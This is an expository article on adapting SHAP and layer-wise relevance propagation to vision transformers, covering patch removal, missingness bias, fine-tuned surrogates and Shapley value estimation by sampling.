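# Adapting SHAP and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation to Vision Transformers

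## Vision transformers, Shapley values and relevance propagation

An image classifier turns a grid of pixels into a score for each class, but the score does not show which parts of the image produced it. Attribution methods give each part of the input a number, its attribution, that measures how much it contributed to a chosen output. Two of the best known are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). SHAP runs the model on versions of the image with parts missing and computes each part's attribution from the changes in the output, so it needs no access to the model's internals. LRP starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

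LRP dates from 2015 and SHAP from 2017, when convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, dominated image recognition. In 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues) showed that a transformer, an architecture from language processing, could match or beat convolutional networks after pre-training on enough images (14 to 300 million in its experiments). Neither explanation method can be applied unchanged to this vision transformer because of how its architecture works.

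### From pixels to a class score

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The model cuts it into square patches with a side of $P = 16$ pixels, which makes

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \cdot 224}{16^2} = 196$$

patches in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 · 16 · 3 = 768 numbers, counting the three colour channels. A learned matrix $E$ maps these numbers to a vector of length $D$, and this vector is the patch's token. From here on the model works with tokens and never returns to the pixels.

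Attention, the operation that will mix the tokens, ignores their order. Left at that, the model would have a bag of patches with no idea of what was next to what. So it adds a position embedding to every token: a learned vector that belongs to one place in the sequence. These vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, and the model has to learn from the data that patch 15 lies directly under patch 1. It also puts one extra token in front, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and from which it will later read its prediction. That makes 197 tokens:

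$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, each with its own weights. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained, ViT-Base, has 12 blocks, tokens of length 768 and 86 million parameters. Every block $\ell$ does two things in turn:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

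$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN stands for LayerNorm, which brings each token to a standard scale. For a token $x$ it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's own entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain $g_j$ and offset $b_j$ to each entry:

$$\text{LN}(x)_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}} + b_j$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

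MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step at which tokens exchange information. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{D_h}$ (where $D_h$ is the length of these vectors), is the attention logit between them. A softmax converts the logits of each query into positive weights that sum to one, and token $i$ receives the weighted sum of all the values:

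$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Suppose a token has attention logits of 2, 1 and 0 towards three tokens. The corresponding attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third logit rises from 0 to 1, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the first two weights fall even though their logits have not changed. This coupling matters later for LRP. Each ViT-Base block runs 12 of these attention operations ("heads") in parallel, with $D_h = 64$, and another matrix combines their outputs.

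The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It consists of two linear layers (768 to 3,072 entries and back) with a smooth activation function called GELU in between. The "$+\,z$" at the end of each line is the residual connection, which adds the output of attention or the feed-forward layer to the token instead of replacing it.

After the last block, the model applies LayerNorm to the class token, a linear layer turns it into one logit per class, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The class token was inherited from language models and is not strictly necessary. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got similar accuracy by averaging the patch tokens instead, once they had adjusted the learning rate.

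Attention weights are only a partial explanation of a prediction, though they are available with every prediction and easy to draw as a heatmap. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that the weights are not specific to a class and leave out everything the rest of the model does, including the feed-forward layers. Weights in later blocks are also hard to map back to the image, because every token can draw on every other from the first block onwards. By the sixth block, the token that started as the top left patch may hold mostly information from elsewhere. An attribution for the image has to account for the whole path from patches to logit, which SHAP and LRP are both designed to do.

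### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the profit of a joint venture among the players who took part. For an image classifier the players are the $d$ patches. A coalition $S$ is a subset of patches that stay visible while the others are missing, and the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output for that coalition, for instance the probability of the class "dog". With $D$ for the set of all patches, the Shapley value of patch $i$ is

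$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when patch $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the patches. It gives every coalition size the same total weight, $1/d$. With 196 patches, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/196, which is also the combined weight of the 195 coalitions that contain a single other patch.

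The weights are no matter of taste, because four axioms force them:

- The shares add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with every patch missing (efficiency).
- Two patches that make the same difference to every coalition get the same share.
- A patch that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If one value function is the sum of two others, each patch's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

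No other way of dividing the output satisfies all four.

A two-patch example shows how the formula works. Suppose the model outputs 0.1 with neither patch visible, 0.6 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The first patch adds 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it is revealed first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The second patch adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 or 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which average to 0.25. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Alone, the patches add only 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.7 in total. The remaining 0.1 arises only when both are visible, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them. Removing one patch at a time from the full image would give 0.6 and 0.3, which counts that 0.1 twice.

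Researchers had applied Shapley values to model predictions before 2017. What Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, added was a common frame and a practical algorithm. They observed that six existing methods, LRP among them, all explain a prediction with the same kind of simple model:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $M$ is the number of features. They then asked for three properties. Local accuracy requires the sum to match the model's output for the actual input. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero. Under consistency, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution must not fall. Only one set of $\phi_i$ has all three properties, and it is the Shapley values.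 It follows that any method of this form that departs from them gives up local accuracy or consistency (or both).

That result holds for a given definition of "missing", which the proof does not provide. Lundberg and Lee used the model's expected output given the remaining features. For an image, this would mean averaging the model's output over all the plausible appearances of the hidden patches. Nobody can compute that exactly for photographs, so SHAP users substitute something simpler, and different substitutes give different Shapley values for the same model and image.

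Their algorithm, KernelSHAP, replaces the long sum with a regression. It fits the linear model $g$ to the outputs for many coalitions by weighted least squares, with the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

for a coalition of $|z'|$ features. For the empty and the full coalition this weight is infinite, which means that the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. In the two-patch example that fixes $\phi_0 = 0.1$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 0.8$. The other two coalitions have equal weight, so the regression looks for the pair closest to 0.5 and 0.2 that sums to 0.8. The answer is again 0.55 and 0.25. The gain over the original formula is that one sampled coalition informs the estimates for all the patches at once, and Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy.

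### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP never removes anything from the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output $f(x)$, usually a class logit in later work, and call it the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, and a neuron's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from above. The main requirement is conservation, which means that no layer may create or destroy relevance:

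$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

The last sum runs over the pixels. For a vision transformer, one can add up the relevance of the pixels in each patch, or stop at the tokens. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Conservation resembles the efficiency axiom, but the totals differ. Shapley values divide the difference between the model's outputs for the full image and for an image with every patch missing, while LRP divides the output itself, which implicitly compares it with zero.

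Conservation alone barely constrains an explanation. Spreading $f(x)$ evenly over all the pixels would satisfy it, and so would giving all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this, defining LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can meet. How informative an LRP explanation is depends on the rule for distributing each neuron's relevance, and most of the later work on transformers consists of finding such rules.

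For an ordinary neuron $j$, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, its activation times the connecting weight, and the contributions add up (with a bias) to $z_j$. The simplest idea is to share relevance in proportion to contribution. If $z_j$ is close to zero, however, the fractions explode. The ε-rule therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

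The constant swallows a little relevance, and so does the bias, so conservation holds only approximately.

The γ-rule, a later addition, gives extra weight to the contributions that agree with the neuron's overall sign. With $z^+$ for the positive part of a contribution, and for a neuron with positive $z_j$, it reads

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

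(For negative $z_j$ the negative parts take the place of the positive ones.) As γ grows without limit this turns into the z+-rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

Consider a neuron with two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 2 to hand down. Under the γ-rule with γ = 0.25, the first input's term becomes 3 + 0.25 · 3 = 3.75 and the denominator 2 + 0.75 = 2.75, so the input gets 3.75/2.75 · 2 ≈ 2.73. The same calculation for each rule gives:

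| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε close to 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 | −0.73 | 2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| z+-rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rules assign the same total relevance but divide it differently among the inputs. The differences are mild here because the contributions do not cancel much. If the second contribution were −2.9, the neuron's total would drop to 0.1. With the same relevance of 2, the ε-rule would then assign 60 and −58, while the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 would assign about 8.8 and −6.8. The γ-rule is useful in practice because in a deep network such swings can compound from layer to layer and appear as speckle in the heatmap. Its drawback is that it weakens evidence against the class, which the z+-rule removes entirely.

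Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely by intuition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) supplied a derivation in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They treat each neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs, approximate that function with a first-order Taylor expansion around a nearby "root point" where it is zero, and take each input's share from the linear terms. For neurons with non-negative inputs, one choice of root point yields the z+-rule. But the choice of root point remains free, and Sixt and Landgraf (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that no set of axioms singles out the result the way Shapley's axioms single out the Shapley value.

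In computing time LRP has a large advantage. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass per explanation, however many patches there are.

### How researchers test attributions

Attributions cannot be checked against known correct values, because nobody knows independently how much each patch mattered to the model. Most tests therefore measure faithfulness, which is how well the attributions match the effect of removing parts of the image. Five tests recur in work on vision transformers. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the first two.

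- Deletion removes pixels or patches from most to least important and measures the area under the curve of the class probability; lower is better.
- Insertion starts from an empty image and adds them in the same order; a higher area is better.
- The area between perturbation curves compares removal in order of least importance with removal in order of most importance; a wide gap is good.
- Faithfulness correlation picks random subsets of patches and correlates the sum of their attributions with the drop in output when they go missing.
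- The Pointing Game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object that a human annotator marked.

The Pointing Game differs from the other four tests because it measures agreement with people. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation would fail this test. A weakness of the other four is that their results depend on how the tester removes a patch.

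### What stands in the way

Applying SHAP starts with the same choice. The value function needs the model's output for an image with, say, 120 of its 196 patches missing, but a classifier trained on whole photographs has no input that means "missing". A black square is still a patch with content, and an image full of black squares is unlike the training data. Transformers, unlike convolutional networks, can leave patches out entirely because attention works on any number of tokens, but the resulting output may not be meaningful.

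The other obstacle for SHAP is the number of model runs it requires. The exact formula needs the model's output for every coalition of patches, and 196 patches form $2^{196}$ coalitions, about $10^{59}$. At a billion runs per second, a single image would take more than $10^{42}$ years. Shapley values must therefore be estimated by sampling, and Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that KernelSHAP needs over 100,000 model runs per image before its estimates settle.

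LRP escapes both problems and meets a different one. Bach and colleagues state the condition under which their rules apply directly: a neuron's activation must have the form

$$x_j = g_j\Big(\sum_i h_{ij}(x_i)\Big)$$

that is, some function of a sum in which each term depends on a single input. Much of the transformer block qualifies. The patch embedding, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and both linear layers of the MLP are weighted sums. GELU acts on one number at a time and can pass its relevance straight through, and the residual connection is a plain addition. Three operations do not fit.

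One problem for relevance propagation is the product of two activations, which occurs twice in every attention head, when queries multiply keys and when attention weights multiply values. In a convolutional network, one factor of each product is a fixed weight, so the other receives all the relevance. But if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result of 2 depends on both, since it would be zero if either were zero. Applying the ε-rule to each factor in turn assigns the full 2 to both, so the same relevance is counted twice.

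The softmax makes relevance hard to propagate because each attention weight depends on all the logits, as the three-token example showed. Also, when all 197 logits are zero, every weight is still 1/197, so a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the inputs cannot assign it to any of them.

LayerNorm divides each entry of a token by a standard deviation computed from all its entries. Doubling the whole token therefore barely changes the output, so a straightforward linear approximation attributes almost nothing to the token. Nearly all the relevance is lost at this step, which the model performs twice in every block.

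## What it means to remove a patch from an image

Shapley values depend on what replaces a missing patch, so the removal method is part of what SHAP explains. Blacking out patches and blurring them set different baselines for the same photograph, and more sampling cannot make up for a poor choice of baseline.

A vision transformer offers more options than a convolutional network:

| Removal method | Change | What other tokens can still attend to |
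|---|---|---|
| Single colour | Fill the patch with black, grey or the dataset's mean colour | A token for a flat square |
| Blur | Smooth the patch's pixels | A token with the patch's rough colours and shapes |
| Random replacement | Paste in a patch from another image | A token with unrelated content |
| Zeroed embedding | Set the patch's token to zero before the first block | A token built from the model's learned offsets |
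| Mask token | Swap in one learned vector that stands for "missing" | The same vector at every gap |
| Token dropping | Delete the token once it has its position embedding | Nothing |
| Attention masking | Keep the token but block all attention to it | Nothing |

Only dropping and masking remove the patch's position from attention entirely. With every other method, the position still has a key and a value, so it receives a share of the attention. This holds even for a zeroed embedding, because LayerNorm turns a vector of zeros into its offsets $b_j$, which the attention matrices then project to a key and a value.

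Pixel replacement is still common, partly because it works on any model. The search methods that Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* perform best on insertion and deletion tests, and they remove regions by mixing in a baseline image. Some fields have a natural value for an empty region. For example, *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) sets the missing parts of a CT scan to the value for air. But scanners don't normally record a block of air in the middle of an organ, and the researchers acknowledge that this replacement may produce artifacts.

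### Robustness and missingness bias

Early results suggested that blanking out patches does little harm to a transformer's accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches of photographs from ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class benchmark. With half of each image gone, a transformer with 22 million parameters (DeiT-S) still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size, managed 0.1%. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with nine tenths of each image missing. Attention in the later blocks concentrated on the patches that were still visible, which may explain these results.

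Another part of the explanation is that many patches in a photograph do not matter much. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranks patches by a score meant to show which patches the class token focuses on, and the highest-scoring patches are mostly background. Masking more than half the patches, starting with the highest scores, did not reduce accuracy, and raised it by 1.2% for one model. Accuracy collapsed when the lowest-scoring patches were masked first.

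These figures measure accuracy, whereas SHAP usually works with the predicted probability. The predicted class can stay the same while its probability drops from 0.95 to 0.4, and SHAP would attribute the whole drop to the missing patches, including any part caused by the black squares.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this kind of distortion in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out the patches, a convolutional network's predictions drifted towards a handful of classes that resemble a photograph full of black squares, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image removed, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original object. A transformer mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class when they dropped the patches' tokens instead. When they blacked out pixels for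 the transformer too, it showed much less bias than the convolutional network but more than with dropped tokens, so both the architecture and the removal method contributed to the difference.

Changing the fill colour made little difference to the convolutional network's bias. Blurring reduced it, but did so by leaving some of the image's content in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it.

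They also measured the damage to explanations, using LIME, a relative of KernelSHAP that fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked images but without the Shapley weights. They explained each prediction with eight different fill colours. For the convolutional network, the patches that came out on top agreed across colours hardly better than random choices would. (The transformer with dropped tokens agreed perfectly, but only because its procedure has no fill colour to vary.)

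Blacking out parts of an image can also distort a transformer's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a fine-tuned vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still in full view. A Shapley value computed from such outputs would count healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour.

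### Leaving the token out

Dropping a token is simple in a plain vision transformer. The model adds the position embeddings as usual, then passes only the remaining tokens to the first block. These tokens keep their original positions, so patch 15 is still encoded as lying below patch 1 even when patches 2 to 14 are removed. If the region to remove covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole token for that patch.

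The practical snag is that different coalitions have different lengths, while graphics processors work best on batches of equal size. Covert and colleagues therefore keep all the tokens and block attention to the missing ones. Let $a_{ij}$ be the attention logit from token $i$ to token $j$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if token $j$ is visible and 0 if it is missing (the class token always counts as visible). Setting the logits of missing tokens to minus infinity, or in code to a very large negative number, gives

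$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j \exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_m s_m \exp(a_{im})}$$

The model applies this mask in every head of every block. The missing tokens still pass through the network and attend to visible ones, but visible tokens can't attend to them. LayerNorm and the feed-forward layer process each token separately, so they don't pass information between tokens. The class token is therefore exactly what it would be if the missing tokens had never existed. If a model averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token, the average must also exclude the missing ones.

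It matters that the mask comes before the softmax. One could also compute the attention weights as usual and then set those of the missing tokens to zero, which is how many vision transformers implement dropout, the random switching-off of connections during training. That gives

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{s_j \exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(a_{im})}$$

The only difference is in the denominator, which still contains the missing tokens. Take again the token with attention logits of 2, 1 and 0, and so weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and remove the token with the logit of 2:

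| | Removed token | Second token | Third token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Mask before the softmax | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Zero after the softmax | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Zeroing after the softmax shrinks the attention output to a third of the weight it should have. The residual connection then adds this weakened output to a token of normal size, and the next LayerNorm rescales only the sum, so it cannot restore the balance between the two. The removed patch's content also still affects the output, because its logit helps determine the weights of the other patches. If its logit had been 0 instead of 2, the two remaining weights would have been 0.58 and 0.21, or 0.79 in total.

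Masking before the softmax also has uses outside attribution. *Cloak* (2026) applies it in every layer of a vision encoder to hide a robot's gripper from the model that controls the robot, and *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses it to cut chosen connections inside vision-language models.

### How well an untuned model copes

Even when patches are removed cleanly, a classifier that has only processed inputs of 197 tokens may not produce a sensible output from 40. With most patches gone, the few that remain receive the attention that the model learned to spread over the whole image.

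Covert and colleagues tested this on a ViT-Base classifier for each of three datasets: everyday objects (ImageNette, ten ImageNet classes), bone X-rays (MURA) and pets. They deleted random patches and compared the class probabilities with those for the full image. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p_y \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Without any fine-tuning, they tried attention masking before the softmax, zeroing after it, zero pixels, zeroed embeddings and random patches from other images. They also fine-tuned two versions of each classifier to handle gaps, one with attention masking and one with zero pixels. Since a patch of zeros always produces the same vector, apart from its position, fine-tuning with zero pixels amounts to teaching the model a mask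 token.

Most methods did well when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. As more patches were removed, the untuned models' predictions moved further from the full-image prediction. The two fine-tuned versions performed about equally well and were the best at every level of removal.

SHAP weights all coalition sizes equally, and 147 of the 196 possible sizes have more than a quarter of the patches missing. Three quarters of the weight in each Shapley value therefore falls in the range where untuned models drift.

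### The surrogate

The fine-tuned copy is called a surrogate. Its purpose is to estimate the quantity in Lundberg and Lee's definition, the model's expected output given the visible patches. Write $f(x)$ for the original classifier's probabilities on the full image and $g(x_S)$ for the surrogate's probabilities when only the patches in $S$ are visible. Covert and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big)\Big]$$

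Each training step picks a coalition size at random between 0 and 196, selects that many patches from an image, and adjusts $g$ to bring its prediction from those patches closer to $f$'s prediction from the whole image. This training requires no labels.

This may look like a demand for the impossible, since a few patches of grey fur cannot tell $g$ what $f$ made of the entire animal. But consider what $g$ should do to keep its average loss low. Fix the coalition and the visible patches, and let $m_y = \mathbb{E}[f_y(x) \mid x_S]$ be the average probability that $f$ gives to class $y$ over all the full images containing those patches. The expected loss splits into two parts:

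$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y f_y(x)\log f_y(x)\,\Big|\,x_S\Big] \;-\; \sum_y m_y \log g_y(x_S)$$

The first part does not depend on the surrogate. The second equals $D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,g(x_S))$ plus a term without $g$, so it is smallest when $g(x_S) = m$. The best surrogate therefore outputs the original model's average prediction over images with the same visible patches. If half the photographs with that grey fur show dogs, to which $f$ gives a "dog" probability of 0.9, and half show wolves, to which it gives 0.1, the surrogate should output a "dog" probability of 0.5.

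Two photographs rarely share exactly the same patches, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. The result also requires every coalition to have some chance of being selected during training, which the random sizes ensure. A classifier trained with random masking from the start needs no surrogate, because by the same argument it learns to estimate the probability of each label given the visible patches. This does not help with a classifier already trained without masking.

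### Conditional and marginal removal

The term "surrogate" and an earlier version of the idea, with squared error in place of the KL divergence, come from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compares two ways of averaging over the missing features. Marginal removal draws them from other data points, regardless of what is visible. Conditional removal averages only over values that fit the visible features:

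$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ stands for the missing features and $x'$ for a random data point. If a photograph of a dog is missing the head, marginal removal would fill the gap with pieces of aeroplanes, lawns and faces, while conditional removal would fill it with plausible dog heads. Filling the gap with a fixed grey square doesn't average over either set of replacements. The surrogate estimates the result of conditional removal without generating any dog heads.

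Frye and colleagues argue that marginal removal tests a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, where its outputs are close to arbitrary. To test this, they built artificial outliers in which five of twenty features broke the usual pattern, and a detector that caught every outlier. Marginal Shapley values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

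In their other main experiment, on concealment, they trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it to stop responding to changes in the entry for sex. The original and fine-tuned networks agreed on 98.5% of people, because the fine-tuned one could infer sex from the other entries. But the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values for both networks were similar.

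The same experiment shows the drawback of conditional removal, which credits a feature for the information it carries, whether or not the model uses that information. If ships in the data are nearly always on water, a patch of sea can get credit for "ship" from a classifier that ignores the sea, because the patch makes a ship elsewhere in the image more likely. This is useful to an auditor looking for hidden bias, but it is a defect for an engineer who wants to know which pixels drive the computation, and a perfect surrogate would not remove it.

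### Is the surrogate still the same model?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so SHAP with a surrogate explains the outputs of a different network from the one deployed. Jain and colleagues raise this problem about RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), an evaluation method that trains new models on images with missing pixels, because what holds for the retrained model may not hold for the original. They also argue that transformers don't need this retraining. When they retrained a transformer with half its tokens dropped, its predictions changed about as often as the original's when parts of the image were removed, whereas retraining made a large difference to the convolutional network.

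This result is hard to reconcile with the drift that Covert and colleagues measured. One reason may be that Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top class, which is a coarser test than KL divergence. That cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because Covert and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy. The models and datasets also differed, and removing patches is more likely to hide a small fracture on an X-ray than a dog that fills the frame. Since SHAP needs usable probabilities from nearly empty images, the case for fine-tuning looks stronger.

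A better reply to the objection is that the surrogate is trained to match the output of $f$, whereas ROAR trains its models on labels, which leaves them free to find their own solution to the task. The surrogate's optimum, $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_S]$, depends only on $f$ and the data, so an ideal surrogate calculates a property of the original model. A real surrogate may only approximate this optimum, and how closely it does so has to be tested. Frye and colleagues could test this on survey data with ten yes-or-no features, where they could work out the conditional average by counting. Their surrogate had a squared error of 0.0441, against 0.0436 for the exact answer. No such check exists for photographs. Also, the Shapley values now add up to the change in the surrogate's output rather than the original model's, and the two outputs can differ slightly even on the full image.

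Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Their method, MCal, applies a linear correction $Wz + b$ to the logits $z$ that the classifier gives for a partly blackened image. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected logits predict the class the classifier chose for the full image, and they recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing patches. Across medical images, text and tables, MCal often left less missingness bias than retraining the model or adding attention masks. On brain scans, it also improved SHAP's explanations.

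They conclude that the bias is often superficial, but their measure supports a weaker claim. It compares how often the classifier predicts each class with and without missing patches, so a classifier that labelled damaged images at random, but in the right proportions, would get a perfect score. Correcting the logits can remove a general bias towards "healthy", but it cannot recover evidence that the frozen network did not extract from the visible patches. MCal seems most useful where fine-tuning is impossible, for example when only a model's logits are available.

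### What the gaps give away

Deleting a patch still leaves information about its position, because the visible tokens keep their position embeddings and so reveal exactly which patches are missing. If the gaps trace the outline of a bird, that outline is evidence for "bird". When Covert and colleagues deleted the patches with the highest attributions under their method and retrained a classifier on the rest, accuracy fell more slowly than with several rival methods, probably because the deleted patches marked out the object. When they retrained without position embeddings, their method produced the fastest fall for small numbers of deleted patches.

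SHAP's coalitions mostly avoid this leak because the patches are sampled without regard to the image. Any given pattern of gaps is equally likely for a bird and a bus, so the surrogate can learn nothing about the object from it. The leak could return if the players are superpixels (irregular segments that follow the edges in the image) instead of square patches. A surrogate fine-tuned with such segments removed could learn to recognise objects from the shapes of the gaps.

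### Models with windows

Dropping tokens requires attention that accepts any set of tokens. But *Swin Transformer* (2021), a widely used design, computes attention within small local windows that shift from one block to the next. Between stages, it merges each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens into one.

Windows and merging both make patches harder to remove. Random removal leaves some windows nearly full and others nearly empty, and a graphics processor cannot handle windows of unequal size in parallel. Attention masking avoids this problem because it keeps every token in place, but once the model has merged three visible tokens and a missing one into a single vector, no later mask can separate them.

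Huang, You and colleagues (2022) developed a workaround for pre-training such models on partial images in *Green Hierarchical Vision Transformer for Masked Image Modeling*. They pack the visible tokens from several windows into groups of equal size and mask attention between tokens from different windows. To keep patch merging from mixing visible and missing content, they remove only squares as large as the model's coarsest patches, usually 32 pixels wide. For SHAP, this would leave 49 players in a 224-pixel image instead of 196 and produce a coarser heatmap.

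Replacing removed patches with zero pixels and using a fine-tuned surrogate may be easier, because it requires no change to the architecture and allows gaps of any size. Naseer and colleagues found that Swin models, like other transformers, tolerate black patches much better than ResNet50 does. Covert and colleagues showed that fine-tuning makes zero pixels as good as attention masking, but only on plain vision transformers, so applying this result to Swin is an extrapolation.

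## Estimating Shapley values by sampling, grouping and gradients

Once a removal method defines the model's output for every coalition, computing the Shapley values only requires averaging. But with 196 patches, the average covers about $10^{59}$ coalitions, so every practical method takes a shortcut. It can run the model on a random sample of coalitions, merge patches into fewer, larger players, or replace most of the removals with gradients. A network can also learn to predict the values. Sampling gets closer to the patches' Shapley values as it draws more coalitions. Grouping gives values for groups of patches instead of individual ones, and gradient methods converge to a slightly different quantity.

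### Random orderings

A patch's Shapley value is its average effect when it joins the others in random order. Permutation sampling applies this definition directly:

1. Shuffle the 196 patches.
2. Run the model with no patch visible, then reveal the patches one by one in the shuffled order and run the model after each.
3. Record how much the output changed when each patch appeared.
4. Repeat with new orderings and average the changes for each patch.

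The first ordering takes 197 model runs and each later one takes 195, because the outputs for the empty and the full image stay the same. If $P_i^r$ is the set of patches that come before patch $i$ in ordering $r$, the estimate after $m$ orderings is

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big[v(P_i^r \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^r)\big]$$

The changes in the model's output within one ordering add up to the difference between its outputs for the complete and empty images, so efficiency holds exactly even after a single ordering. The individual values need many more orderings to become accurate. After $m$ orderings, their standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the patch's effect across orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many model runs.

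Suppose a class probability rises from 0 to 0.9 as 196 patches are added. The average Shapley value is then 0.0046. If a patch's effect has a standard deviation of 0.02, a standard error of 0.0005 (about a tenth of that average) requires $(0.02/0.0005)^2 = 1{,}600$ orderings, or 312,000 runs. Vision transformers' tolerance of missing patches probably makes the problem worse. If many different subsets of patches are enough to recognise a dog, adding a given patch changes the prediction in only a few orderings, and a sample must be large to include enough of them.

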